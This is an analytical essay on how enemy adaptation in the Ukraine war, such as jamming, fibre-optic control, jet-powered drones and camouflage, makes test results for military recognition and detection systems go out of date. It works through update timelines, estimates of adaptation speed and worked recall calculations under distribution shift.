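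Adam Bry, chief executive of the American drone maker Skydio, told a US congressional committee that electronic warfare in Ukraine "evolves every few weeks" (Bry (2024), in *Statement of Adam Bry*). Bry was promoting drones that adapt through software, so he had a commercial reason to describe the threat as fast-changing, and his statement does not list which bands changed or when. But even much slower change would affect drone detectors. A detector that monitors only last month's frequencies misses a drone that has moved to another. When the enemy starts jamming a new band, the detector also has to pick out drones against interference that its test recordings don't contain.

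### A drone that met the wrong requirements

Skydio's earlier X2 drone shows what can happen when requirements are written for an enemy that hardly jams. Skydio's team told CSIS that the company designed the X2 around US military requirements from the early 2010s, which were meant for places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where there was little or no electronic warfare. The X2's radio used static frequencies. Skydio donated hundreds of drones to Ukraine within weeks of the 2022 invasion. Russian jamming broke the X2's communications and cut its range, and Skydio's reputation among Ukrainian forces suffered.

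This drone had good test results. Before the invasion, the US Army had chosen Skydio for the final stage of a programme to give soldiers small reconnaissance drones. Skydio said at the time that the Army had assessed the candidates against its performance specification in a "Limited User Test" and collected feedback from soldiers. Shephard Media's *US Army picks Skydio for unit-level ISR* identifies the drone as the X2D, the military version of the X2, and counts five other entrants. As with the census digits, more tests under the same conditions would not have exposed the problem.

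The account of why the X2 failed comes from its manufacturer, Skydio, whose team also says it had warned of the problem. Skydio had an obvious interest in blaming its customer's requirements, but not in inventing an embarrassing failure. The jammers broke the drone's link to its operator, so this was not a failure of recognition. The case is relevant because the test result went out of date once the enemy no longer matched the one the test assumed.

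Skydio could not fix the problem by adding an entry to a library either, so it developed a new drone, the X10D, that resists jamming and navigates without GPS. Its staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 during development. Bry told Congress that the X10 had passed "demanding operational tests in Ukraine". If jamming there really changes every few weeks, that result should also have included the date of the tests.

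Buyers can find such weaknesses earlier by including jamming in their tests. ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* reports that in a trial in Alaska, one American prototype attack drone repeatedly failed to find its target when jammed. The result disappointed the Pentagon unit running the trial, but it came before any soldier depended on the drone.

### When there is no signal

From mid-2024 Russian forces gained an advantage with attack drones controlled through a long optical fibre instead of a radio link. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) points out that wire-guided weapons are decades old, and that the drones were simple and therefore easy to mass-produce. By June 2025 Ukraine was racing to catch up. Mick Ryan, writing for Australia's Lowy Institute, calls these drones impossible to jam and notes that they are harder to detect because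 they transmit nothing.

Knowing a drone's type may not be enough to tell whether it has a radio link. The Shrike 10-F, which a British company developed with the Ukrainian firm SkyFall, "can be operated via fiber optic cable", according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). An evaluator would need to know how many of the enemy's drones are actually controlled by fibre-optic cable.

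Suppose a radio detector finds 90% of radio-controlled drones but none of those controlled by optical fibre. If a share s of all enemy drones use fibre, the detector's recall over all drones is 0.9 × (1 − s), which is 72% if a fifth use fibre and 45% if half do. Estimating s requires data from another source, because the detector does not register fibre drones.

A drone that switches to a new frequency still leaves a trace on any receiver that covers the band, so an analyst can notice it, label it and add it to the test set. A fibre-optic drone is controlled through a cable, so a receiver that monitors radio control links records the same thing as when no drone is present. A detector that relies on those recordings will raise an alarm equally often in both cases, which means its recall on fibre-optic drones equals its false-alarm rate. Retraining cannot change this, because the recordings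 contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases.

A detector's silence also becomes weaker evidence that no drone is present. Imagine that a drone is present in 10 of every 100 listening periods and that false alarms are rare enough to ignore. If all the drones use radio, a detector with 90% recall misses one of them and stays silent in 91 periods, so a drone is present in about 1% of the silent periods. If half the drones switch to fibre, the detector misses 5.5 on average and stays silent in 95.5 periods, so a drone is present in nearly 6% of them. This is concept drift, because the same input, silence, should now be labelled "drone" about five times as often.

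A test of radio detection, however recent, therefore does not measure how well a system detects fibre-optic drones. The detector's logs could even be reassuring, because an enemy switch to fibre would look the same in them as a drop in the number of drones. Only another kind of sensor, or reports from people under attack, can show what the detector is missing.

Cameras and air-defence radars don't depend on a drone's control link, so a change to the link doesn't make their test results less valid. But the enemy may try to evade those sensors next. The Lowy Institute describes how Ukraine responded with teams that combine sensors and interceptor drones, and how Russian crews then flew higher and painted their drones to make them harder for Ukrainian operators to spot. The original change in radio signals had led to a covariate shift in the images, because the drones now looked different.

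Russia's headquarters also began transmitting less by radio. Unmanned Airspace reports that after Ukraine destroyed Russian command posts in July 2022, Russia moved its major headquarters farther back and connected them by cable, partly through Ukraine's civilian telephone network. Units from the battalion down mostly kept unencrypted analogue radios. Anyone mapping the Russian army from intercepted transmissions would still have detected the battalions but would have missed much of the command above them.

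### Engines that sound different

Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, uses sound to recognise aircraft, including helicopters, cruise missiles and drones with petrol engines. CSIS puts its detection range at up to 4.8 kilometres for drones and its false positive rate at 1.6%. The false positive rate measures mistaken alarms, so an air defence commander cannot use it to work out what share of drones the network detects, or what share of a new type it would detect.

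Russia's jet-powered Gerans are an example of an altered signal. A model trained on petrol engines might miss them or mistake them for cruise missiles. Microphones can still record the new sound, and Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model on a new type of weapon. But a drone that flies higher sounds fainter at the microphone and may eventually be lost in the background noise. At that point, more recordings from the same microphones don't help, just as they don't help with fibre-optic drones.

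A missed sound can also affect other sensors. Ukraine keeps many of its radars switched off so that Russia can't locate and attack them, and turns them on mainly in response to acoustic alerts. If the sound model doesn't recognize a new engine, a radar that could easily have tracked the drone may stay off. The radar's test result would still be accurate, but it applies only when the radar is on.

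### How long does it take to update a library?

The US Air Force keeps its libraries in mission data files, which tell an aircraft which emitters to expect and sometimes how to respond. The Department of the Air Force's manual *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) sets out four steps: detect a change, determine its impact, reprogram the system and deliver the update. If a radar has only moved to a new frequency, editing the file may be enough. But if the radar behaves in a way the file was not designed to describe, engineers must rewrite the aircraft's flight software or replace hardware.

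Published figures for an update range from three hours to nearly two years. Colonel Josh Koslov, who commanded the wing that did much of this work, told reporters that it had updated F-15s and B-52s quarterly and that this was "not good enough" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The wing's new goal was three hours. C4ISRNET's *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates* (2024) reports the wing's progress a year later. The best-documented case for the F-35 fighter is in DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the fiscal 2017 report by the Pentagon's operational testing office.

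| Time | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours or less | Updates to more than half of 70 Air Force systems, as of June 2024 | C4ISRNET |
| 24 hours (goal) | Emergency change, from validation to release | Department of the Air Force |
| 72 hours (goal) | Urgent change, from validation to delivery to flying units | Department of the Air Force |
| Weeks or months | Best case for a non-routine file update on one known threat, around 2021 | Vedula and colleagues |
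| 12–15 months | Complete, fully verified set of F-35 files, begun in summer 2017 | DOT&E |
| Nearly 2 years | Typical update to flight software, around 2021 | Vedula and colleagues |

These figures conflict less than they seem to because they cover different parts of the process. The manual's 24 and 72 hours begin only after someone has validated the need for a change. Koslov's three hours begin once a frontline unit has recorded the new signal and starts sending it back. Before that, someone has to catch the emitter transmitting. Experts interviewed by Vedula and colleagues said this takes a day at best, typically days to months, and years at worst. Preparing the intelligence then typically took a month, and writing the file another six months. The three-hour figure is also more recent and comes from the commander whose wing had set the goal. Koslov did not say which systems had met it,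 and Breaking Defense expected decades-old electronics to be much harder to update so quickly.

An update may be necessary even if no enemy has changed anything. In 2024 the US Navy sent the carrier Abraham Lincoln and its Marine F-35s from the western Pacific to the Middle East. *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (Smith, 2024) reports that the squadron's new mission data file included more than 100 intelligence changes and that the team produced it in half the usual time. The squadron needed the new file because its aircraft were about to meet a different set of emitters, even though the old file was as accurate as before.

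Testing takes up part of this time. The Air Force manual requires reprogramming centres to test every change in the laboratory, by simulation, analysis or trials on real equipment, but to flight-test it only "if required". In an emergency, the new file goes out before technicians check that it works with the ground equipment that loads and tests it. Vedula and colleagues found that testing and certifying a file takes hours, while testing new flight software can take from several months to nearly two years.

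A finished laboratory test may still be unrealistic. In 2017 the laboratory that prepared the F-35's files had too few signal generators to imitate a dense air defence, in which many radars transmit at once. New generators would imitate each signal more accurately, but DOT&E warned that the laboratory would still have too few. So a file could contain the right entry for every radar and pass its test, and the evaluators would still not know how well the aircraft could tell those radars apart in combat.

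### Editing an entry and retraining a model

Much of this experience also applies to models that learn from examples. They too depend on someone noticing the change and collecting data on it, and a fast update is little use if the enemy's new equipment has hardly been seen. A learned model may handle small changes better. A library with strict limits rejects a signal just outside them, while a model might still recognise it from its other features. But many classifiers must choose one of their known labels, so they mislabel a new signal that a library would have reported as unknown.

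The bigger difference is what an update can affect. If an engineer extends the search radar's entry in the invented library from 3,000 to 3,060 MHz, only the answers for signals between those two frequencies can change. The engineer can compare the old and new entries and check whether the added range overlaps another emitter's.

A neural network recognizes the search radar and the striped truck using mostly the same internal numbers. Its score for a class is f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the full set of those numbers. Training on striped trucks changes θ by some amount Δθ. For a small change, the score for any other input x′, such as a picture of a tank, changes by about ∇f(x′; θ) · Δθ, where ∇f measures how sensitive that score is to each internal number. Because the classes share most of these numbers, this product is seldom exactly zero. Most of the changes in score may be harmless,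 and some may be improvements, but nobody can tell which answers will flip by reading the changed numbers, so the evaluator has to retest tanks and every other class that matters.

Changes to libraries and conventional software can also cause unexpected problems. Vedula and colleagues found that programmers sometimes put workarounds into mission data files to compensate for faults in the flight software, and that these could clash with later software updates. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports in fiscal 2025 against one new version of the aircraft's software. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate regression testing (repeating old tests after a change). But the F-35's engineers could trace a fault to particular lines of code, which the developer of a retrained network usually cannot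 do.

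## How fast does the enemy adapt?

Slow updates are good enough if the enemy adapts even more slowly. Published estimates of how long adaptation takes in Ukraine range from two or three days to about seven months, while Russia's jet-powered drones took two and a half years to go from first use to mass use. The estimates differ mostly because people timed different things.

The adaptation cycle is the time from one side fielding a measure to the other side fielding an effective answer. Honcharuk, who advised the first commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces (the military branch for drones), describes almost the same interval in *Winning Time* (2026). It ends at "the point at which the enemy's answer to [the measure] works". People can still disagree about when that point comes, because an answer can work in one brigade months before most of the army has it.

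### Who made the estimates, and from what

Two of the most specific estimates date from the summer of 2025, one from Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American think tank CNA, and the other from the war correspondent David Kirichenko. The journalist David Axe reported both in early 2026 for CEPA, another US think tank. Axe is less precise in his own summary. He first puts the adaptation cycle at a few weeks, then says the war changes 12 times faster than the American development cycle of three or four years, which would make it three or four months.

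*Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, gives figures that fall each year but no source or method for them. *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (Defense.info, 2025) gives two very different figures for Russia and doesn't explain how they were measured.

Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* is much more open about its method. Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers, though some were Australian officials and experts. Mick Ryan's estimate in *The Adaptation Battle Intensifies* is an impression from his fifth research visit to Ukraine.

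| Estimate | Who made it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks to three months | Bendett, summer 2025 | Development of new drones and of defences against them |
| Typically a few months, at times a few weeks | Kirichenko, summer 2025 | Adaptation and countermeasure |
| Seven months in 2022, five or six in 2023, three or four in 2024, four to six weeks by early 2025 | The Strategist, September 2025 | How long a new technology stays in service |
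| Three to six months | Defense.info, June 2025 | How far Russian changes lag behind Ukrainian innovations |
| A month or more in early 2023, as little as two or three days by 2024–25 | Defense.info, June 2025 | How soon Russia counters a Ukrainian innovation |
| Weeks | Molloy, for mid-2024 to mid-2026 | Innovation cycles for drones |
| Six months | Ryan | How long until "it is a different war" |

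These figures could all be right. Suppose Ukraine fields a new drone radio on 1 March. A Russian unit manages to jam it on 4 March, and suitable jammers reach most of the front in June. Ukraine withdraws the radio in July, and Russia fields its own version in August. In this case, the first countermeasure takes three days to appear, countermeasures take three months to come into wide use, the radio stays in service for four months, and Russia takes five months to copy it.

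Time in service is a poor guide to how long a test result stays valid. Armies replace equipment that still works when something cheaper or better becomes available, and they sometimes keep equipment that the enemy has learned to beat. According to Molloy, seven Ukrainian companies made drones in 2022 and more than 500 made them in 2025. The average time in service would fall with so many companies releasing new versions, even if Russia reacted no faster than before.

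Estimates from memory are probably also too short. A measure that the enemy never counters has no completed cycle, so it drops out of the average. If the enemy counters five measures after one month each, and another five still work after a year, the completed cycles average one month, even though half the measures lasted at least a year. People at the front also have good reason to remember the measures that the enemy countered quickly.

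Bendett's range is still credible for drones and their radios, since Kirichenko and Molloy give similar estimates. But it covers the time the enemy takes to first counter a small piece of equipment, so an evaluator can't conclude from it that a test set of vehicle images goes out of date after three months.

### What happened to the Excalibur shells

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to set coordinates by GPS. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported on confidential assessments that Ukraine's military command had prepared since the previous autumn. Early in 2023, observers saw more than half of the Excalibur shells hit their targets. Over the next several months the hit rate fell below 10%, and the Ukrainian analysts blamed Russian jamming of GPS. The United States stopped supplying the shells in late 2023.

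This is one of the few published before-and-after measurements from the war, but the second figure is uncertain. The Ukrainian study warned that crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and that nobody observed many of them land. Suppose observers saw half the late shells, and 8% of those hit. The true rate for all the shells could be anywhere from 4% to 54%. The top of that range would require every unseen shell to hit, which is hard to believe, but a true rate of 15% or 20% would not be surprising. Two measurements also can't show whether the rate fell steadily or dropped suddenly as jammers reached each sector.

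The JDAM, a satellite-guided bomb, went through more than one round of adaptation. Ukraine began using it in February 2023, to Russia's surprise. Success rates dropped within weeks, and some bombs missed by as much as three-quarters of a mile. In May the Americans delivered more resistant guidance systems. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its low in July, although it stayed above 60% for much of the year. A hit rate measured in any one of those months could have been much too high or too low as an estimate for the next quarter.

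Other weapons remained more effective. Nearly 90% of GBU-39 bombs struck their targets, but Ukraine first received them in November 2023 and the last assessments date from April 2024, so that figure covers about five months at most. Ukrainian officials told the Post that they expected the weapons that worked in spring 2024 to become much less effective within a year.

None of this measures the decay of an AI model. Excalibur flies to a location without recognising anything, and jamming stops it from determining its position. GPS jamming doesn't change how a tank looks in an image. Russia had also invested in jammers for years before the war, so it only had to deploy a known countermeasure. An enemy who wants to defeat a recognition model may need longer, because it has to find out what the model relies on, or less time, because paint is cheaper than a jammer. The fall from 50% to 10% therefore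 can't be applied to a model's recall.

Even so, a commander who planned in late 2023 with the hit rate from early that year would have expected more than five times as many hits as observers were then recording.

### First appearance and spread

In January 2024, Ukrainian forces downed one of the first jet-powered attack drones Russia used, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*. These drones played a minor role for the next two years. Russia had begun setting up production of the jet-powered Geran-3 by February 2025, but faster Ukrainian interceptor drones could catch it. Russia reportedly stopped making it and turned to the Geran-4 and Geran-5.

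Russia then increased its jet drone launches about eightfold in two months. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counts about 350 launches in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August* reports 2,800 the following month.

How much this growth mattered for the average can be worked out from the monthly report in the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones in October 2026, and Ukraine destroyed 4,859, or 75%. It intercepted 66% of the jet-powered ones and 89% of the conventional ones. If s is the share of jet drones, and all these figures use the same definitions, then

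0.66s + 0.89(1 − s) = 0.75

and s is about 0.6. So jet drones made up roughly 60% of launches and pulled the overall rate 14 percentage points below the rate for conventional drones. In June they had made up about 6% of long-range drones, going by Welsch's count of the total. With that share, the same gap of 23 points between the two types would have lowered the overall rate by only 1.4 points.

A new weapon's first appearance therefore barely changes an average, however badly the defence handles it. But a system can then no longer be said to recognise everything the enemy flies, and evaluators know what data they need to start collecting. They had more than two years' notice before the jets spread. Harasym and colleagues write that Ukraine's military and political leaders still failed to anticipate the spread.

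Data from successful interceptions also lag behind the spread of jet drones. Jet drones were about 60% of the October launches but only about 53% of the drones Ukraine destroyed, because a larger share of them got through. A test set built from destroyed drones would have under-represented the type that was hardest to stop.

Ukraine's countermeasure also took time to spread after it first appeared. At the end of August, an unnamed Ukrainian official said the country already had drones that could shoot down the newest Gerans, but only a few hundred of the thousands it needed (Meduza, *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down*, 2026). The interception rate for jet drones rose from 50–60% in the summer to 66% in October (Muchitsch, *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, 2026). For 22–28 November, it was 77%, compared with 91% for other drones, according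 to General Staff figures (Vivdych, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, 2026).

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones intercepted | Slower drones intercepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | – | 95–98% | Meduza |
| Summer | 50–60% | – | Muchitsch |
| October | 66% | 89% | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| 22–28 November | 77% | 91% | Vivdych |

The length of the cycle depends on whether it ends when the first countermeasure works or when that countermeasure is in wide use. Ukraine had a working countermeasure within about three months of the June launches, but it was not yet in wide use in late November, when jet drones were more than twice as likely to get through as other drones.

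Shorter periods give much less reliable figures. In late September, Zoria (2026) reported a 55% kill rate for jet drones in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*. A few days later the Air Force shot down 84% of them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*. Ukraine's defences can't have improved by 29 percentage points in that time. Like the Excalibur series, these figures are not recognition rates, because defenders can recognise every jet drone and still have nothing fast enough to catch it.

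### Why some changes take hours and others years

A crew can repaint a truck in an afternoon without a factory and perhaps without permission. Russia's two striped patterns appeared within two days of each other. A radio change takes days or weeks if the equipment already covers the new frequency, and longer if someone has to make new parts. According to Molloy, the radio links of small attack drones mainly used 868 and 915 MHz in 2023, then spread between 2024 and 2025 to a range from 300–400 MHz up to 1,200 MHz. Each step may have been quick, but the whole shift took a year or more. The jet drones needed new assembly lines and small turbojet engines, which Russia imports from China as civilian products.

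A single expiry date for a whole test set makes little sense, because recordings of drone radios may already be useless while pictures of truck chassis from the same week are still good.

An army can make even a large change quickly if the equipment already exists. In October 2025, Russian vehicles began to advance under thick fog, because most Ukrainian drones had daylight cameras. Ukraine then fitted many of its drones with existing thermal cameras, which see through fog. Axe, citing the Institute for the Study of War, writes that Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the year. Territory depends on much besides cameras, so these dates are only a rough guide to how fast Ukraine adapted. The change also affected Ukraine's own AI, because any recognition model on those drones would now receive thermal images, whatever kind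 it had been tested on.

The speed of adaptation depends as much on organisation as on engineering. Kirichenko attributes Ukraine's speed to close contact between developers and soldiers at the front. Volunteers and start-ups could supply units directly, though The Strategist notes that this also produced a jumble of incompatible systems. Official approval could be slow even in wartime. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian non-profit that supplies the army with technology, said it took nine months to certify a mobile drone-repair workshop, although the non-profit had written the criteria.

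Russia started more slowly, which Defense.info blames on a centralised command that at first couldn't coordinate its jammers. Russia has since organised its learning. Its engineers take captured drones apart, and its forces assess new equipment by studying videos that Ukrainians post on social media. *Adaptation War*, Ryan's report for the American think tank SCSP, finds that both armies have "learned to learn" faster, and that Russia now exchanges lessons with Iran, North Korea and China. Part of this rests on Ryan's interviews with senior Ukrainian officers, who know the Russian system from the outside but have seen its results for years.

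Ryan calls the Russians fast followers whose main advantage is scaling up production quickly. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, goes further. He told The Strategist that "innovation is not the decisive factor" and that the real competition is in producing more. This fits the jet drones, where Russia's lead came from quantity. But Russia moved first with both jet drones and fibre-optic ones, which fits less well with the idea that it always trails by three to six months.

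Central organisation probably affects the pattern of change as well as its speed. When each crew improvises, the enemy's vehicles come to differ in many small ways, and a test set becomes slightly out of date in each of them. If a headquarters instead picks one solution and a factory makes thousands, little may change for months before most of the data change at once. An evaluator could not have predicted that change from the steady scores of the preceding months.

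### Equipment that lasts

Much of what both armies use has hardly changed in years. Russia introduced the propeller-driven Shahed in August 2022, and it was still the long-range weapon that Ukraine intercepted most in September 2026. Ukraine intercepted 2,722 of them that month, compared with 1,935 jet-powered Shaheds, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). The same list includes Kalibr and Kh-101 cruise missiles, both designed before the war. The Strategist's figure of four to six weeks can't apply to whole weapons like these, so it must refer to smaller things, such as software, radios or versions of a small drone.

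This stability makes sense because a factory that makes thousands of drones a month loses output when it changes the design, and an army with large stocks will use them up even if the enemy has an answer. Honcharuk adds that a side whose units update only once a year can still compensate by accepting more losses. Russia could keep launching propeller Shaheds after Ukraine had learned to stop 95% or more of them, because it did not need every one to get through.

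A stable design helps a recognition model only while the sensor's view of it stays similar. The Shahed kept its shape but flew higher, and a T-72 fitted with a metal shell has the same hull, but most of it is hidden. Tests of how well a model recognizes vehicle types in plain view should therefore stay valid longest, perhaps for years. Tests that depend on radio settings, surface appearance or a particular mix of weapons should go out of date much sooner. This ordering is an inference from how fast the equipment changes. No public data tracks a single recognition model's recall through the war.

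## How much can one enemy change lower a tested score?

The damage from an enemy change depends on how common the changed targets are and how much worse the model does on them.

### Recall as a weighted average

Divide the enemy's targets into variants, such as bare tanks, tanks with cages and tanks under netting, so that every target belongs to exactly one. Let wᵢ(t) be the share of all real targets at time t that belong to variant i, and let rᵢ be the model's recall on that variant. A target picked at random belongs to variant i with probability wᵢ(t), and the model then finds it with probability rᵢ. Recall over all targets is therefore

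R(t) = w₁(t)r₁ + w₂(t)r₂ + …

with shares that add up to 1. If the model stays the same and each variant keeps looking the same to the sensor, the recalls are constants and only the shares move.

Here is an invented example. A model finds 950 of 1,000 test targets, a recall of 95%. The enemy then introduces a variant that the test set does not contain, and the model finds it only half the time. If w is the new variant's share,

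R = 0.95(1 − w) + 0.50w = 0.95 − 0.45w.

Suppose the share grows steadily from nothing to 40% in six weeks:

| Week | Share of new variant | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 95% |
| 1 | 7% | 92% |
| 2 | 13% | 89% |
| 3 | 20% | 86% |
| 4 | 27% | 83% |
| 5 | 33% | 80% |
| 6 | 40% | 77% |

Recall falls by three percentage points a week. If the army requires 90% recall, the system stops meeting that requirement after about 1.7 weeks, or 12 days, when the loss in recall (0.45w) reaches 0.05. At that point, 11% of the enemy's targets have changed (w = 0.11), and the rest still look just as they did in the test.

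Recall falls by the new variant's share times the gap between the old recall and the recall on the variant. If the model never found the variant, the claim would fail in less than six days, when the variant's share was just over 5%, and recall would fall to 57% by week six.

Steady growth is a simplification. Russia's jet-powered drones stayed rare for two years, then their number grew eightfold in two months. The formula still works for that kind of growth, but the claim would hold for a long time and then fail quickly.

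### Why more old images don't help

The original test also has a sampling error. With 1,000 independent targets and a recall of 95%, the margin of error is 2√(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points either way. The enemy's change lowers recall by more than that within four days.

Suppose the evaluators label another 9,000 images from the same period as the first 1,000. The margin of error shrinks to about 0.4 points, but the best estimate of when the claim fails is still 1.7 weeks after the variant appears. With 1,000 images, the true starting recall could plausibly be anywhere from 93.6% to 96.4%, so the claim could fail between 1.2 and 2.1 weeks. With 10,000, that range narrows to 1.5 to 1.8 weeks.

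If the evaluators had measured the 50% recall on 30 pictures of the new variant, the margin of error would be 18 points either way. That margin alone would mean the score could expire after anywhere from 1.2 to 2.8 weeks. Another 30 pictures of the variant would narrow that range more than the 9,000 old pictures would.

### A drop measured on real photographs

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) measured how much camouflage lowers a detector's score. The team, mostly from TNO, trained the detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on web photographs of up to seven of those types, with and without camouflage. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that depends on whether the detector gives the right label, how well it outlines the vehicle and how many false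 alarms it raises.

| Test photographs | Number | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 190 | 86.6 |
| Foliage | 93 | 54.1 |
| Netting | 141 | 60.4 |
| Multi-spectral camouflage | 69 | 75.4 |
| All camouflaged | 303 | 56.8 |

The detector lost about 30 points overall, even though most of the vehicles were close to the camera and clearly visible. Its main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. But the test had no paired photographs of the same vehicle with and without camouflage, so some of the drop may come from other differences between the pictures. The multi-spectral photographs also cover only four vehicle types.

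These mAP scores can't go into the formula for recall. Recall is the proportion of targets found, so the recalls of separate groups combine into a weighted average. mAP doesn't combine this way because it is first computed for each vehicle type and depends on false alarms across the whole test set. Averaging the scores for the three kinds of camouflage, weighted by number of photographs, gives about 62, not 56.8. An evaluator who wants to recalculate a score when the enemy's mix changes should therefore keep the counts of found and missed targets for each variant.

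### What the average hides

In week one of the invented example, the model misses half of the new variant's targets but still meets its requirement, with an overall recall of 92%. A model could miss every target of one variant and still pass if that variant made up no more than about 5% of the total.

The enemy may concentrate a new variant in one part of the front. If one battalion receives all the new vehicles, the system's recall is 50% for the unit facing it from the first day, while the national average has barely moved. That unit's commander needs to know the recall for each variant.

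A single score can also hide where in the picture a detector fails. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, mapped the errors of a detector for people and vehicles in drone video and found that most of its wrong or missing detections were near the edges of the picture. If the enemy's movements put more targets near the edges, overall recall would fall even though the targets looked the same.

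Overall recall can also fall while the model gets better at finding every type of target. The model in the earlier example finds 90% of vehicles and 50% of soldiers on foot. If a better camera raises these figures to 92% and 60%, but soldiers go from 20% to 80% of the targets, overall recall drops from 82% to about 66%.

To see why, split the change into two parts:

R₁ − R₀ = Σ(wᵢ₁ − wᵢ₀)rᵢ₀ + Σwᵢ₁(rᵢ₁ − rᵢ₀)

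where 0 marks the old period and 1 the new one. The first sum changes only the mix and comes to −24 points. The second changes only the recalls and adds 8.4 points, for a total of −15.6. Economists have used this kind of split since the 1970s under the name Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, and *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) connects it to the study of failing models. An evaluator who saw only the total would probably blame the camera.

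### The worst case

If nobody has measured recall on the new variant, a general bound still limits the damage. Let ℓ be a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a missed target and 0 for a found one. Let P be the distribution of targets and labels in the test and Q their distribution now. Then

|E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ]| ≤ TV(P, Q).

E means the expected value. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under P and Q. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

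The bound holds because Q makes some cases more likely than they were under P, and the extra probability across those cases adds up to TV. The average loss rises most if the model fails on all of these cases and succeeds on all those that became rarer, and it then rises by TV. By the same reasoning, it can fall by at most TV. *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (2018) uses the same property of total variation to bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data.

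In the invented example, if the new variant never looks like an old target, the distance equals the variant's share. By week six that share is 0.4, so the bound guarantees only that recall is at least 55%, while actual recall is 77%. Someone relying on the bound would have to withdraw the 90% claim when the share reaches 5%, after about five days instead of 12.

With real images the bound is usually much looser, because the distance counts every difference, including those that have no effect on the model. Suppose a camera prints the month in the corner of each picture, and all of the new pictures but none of the old ones were taken in January. The distance is then 1, so the bound allows recall to be anything from 0 to 100%, even if the model ignores the printed month completely. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) stresses that many shifts have no effect on a given model and some improve its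 performance.

The distance is also hard to measure. Two sets of photographs taken on the same day will have no picture in common, pixel for pixel, so an evaluator who simply compared the two sets would get a distance of 1 even though nothing had changed. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) objects to this type of bound both because the distance inflates it and because nobody can estimate that distance accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions.

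Their alternative counts only the differences that a limited family of models can detect. The evaluator trains a classifier to tell old pictures from new ones, which requires no vehicle labels. If the best classifier in the family does little better than guessing, the distance is small. But the bound also includes the lowest combined error that any single model in the family could achieve on the old and new data. Estimating that error requires labels from the new period, which are scarce when a variant has just appeared.

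A new variant also makes it harder to measure how far the correct labels have changed, because the evaluator has to compare labels for the same inputs in both periods, and an input that never occurred before has no old label. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) argues that this mismatch makes existing bounds loose and impossible to estimate, and proposes a different distance to avoid it. For the evaluator in the example, labelling a few dozen pictures of the new variant would be simpler.

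### Foliage or the enemy?

In the cases so far, the cause of the drop was known. In practice, an evaluator may see only that recall fell between winter and spring. New leaves on the trees could explain the drop, but so could any changes the enemy made to its vehicles during those months.

The season alone can have a large effect on a drone detector's score, even when nobody is trying to evade it. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, tested a detector on recordings from two urban sites with trees in the background. The cameras at each site had the same position and field of view in summer and winter. At one site the detector missed 31.3% of drones in summer and 20.8% in winter. At the other it missed 7.6% in summer and 2.5% in winter.

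Leaves may not explain the whole difference. At the first site, the summer recordings contained more very small drones, which are harder to find. At the second site, the drones looked smaller in winter, yet the detector missed fewer of them. It outlined them less accurately in winter, though, so winter was the worse season on a stricter measure. Leaves may also affect the detection of vehicles under trees differently from that of drones in front of them. Still, the difference is ten points, and in the invented example the enemy's new variant takes more than three weeks to lower the score that much.

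Part of a drop in accuracy may come from later data being harder for any model. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) accounts for this by dividing the old model's accuracy on later data by the accuracy of a model trained on that data. In a test on American school portraits, the old model's accuracy fell from about 99% to 77% around 1970, but that was still about 90% of the newer models' accuracy. The newer models therefore scored roughly 86%, so more than half of the drop came from harder pictures and the rest from the old model being out of date.

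Iovine and colleagues also define a "Stability Horizon", the time for which the old model keeps at least a chosen fraction of the newer model's accuracy. An army with a fixed requirement of 90% accuracy can't use this as an expiry date, because it only compares the two models. If heavy foliage limits every model to 70%, the old model fails the requirement even though it may be as accurate as any other.

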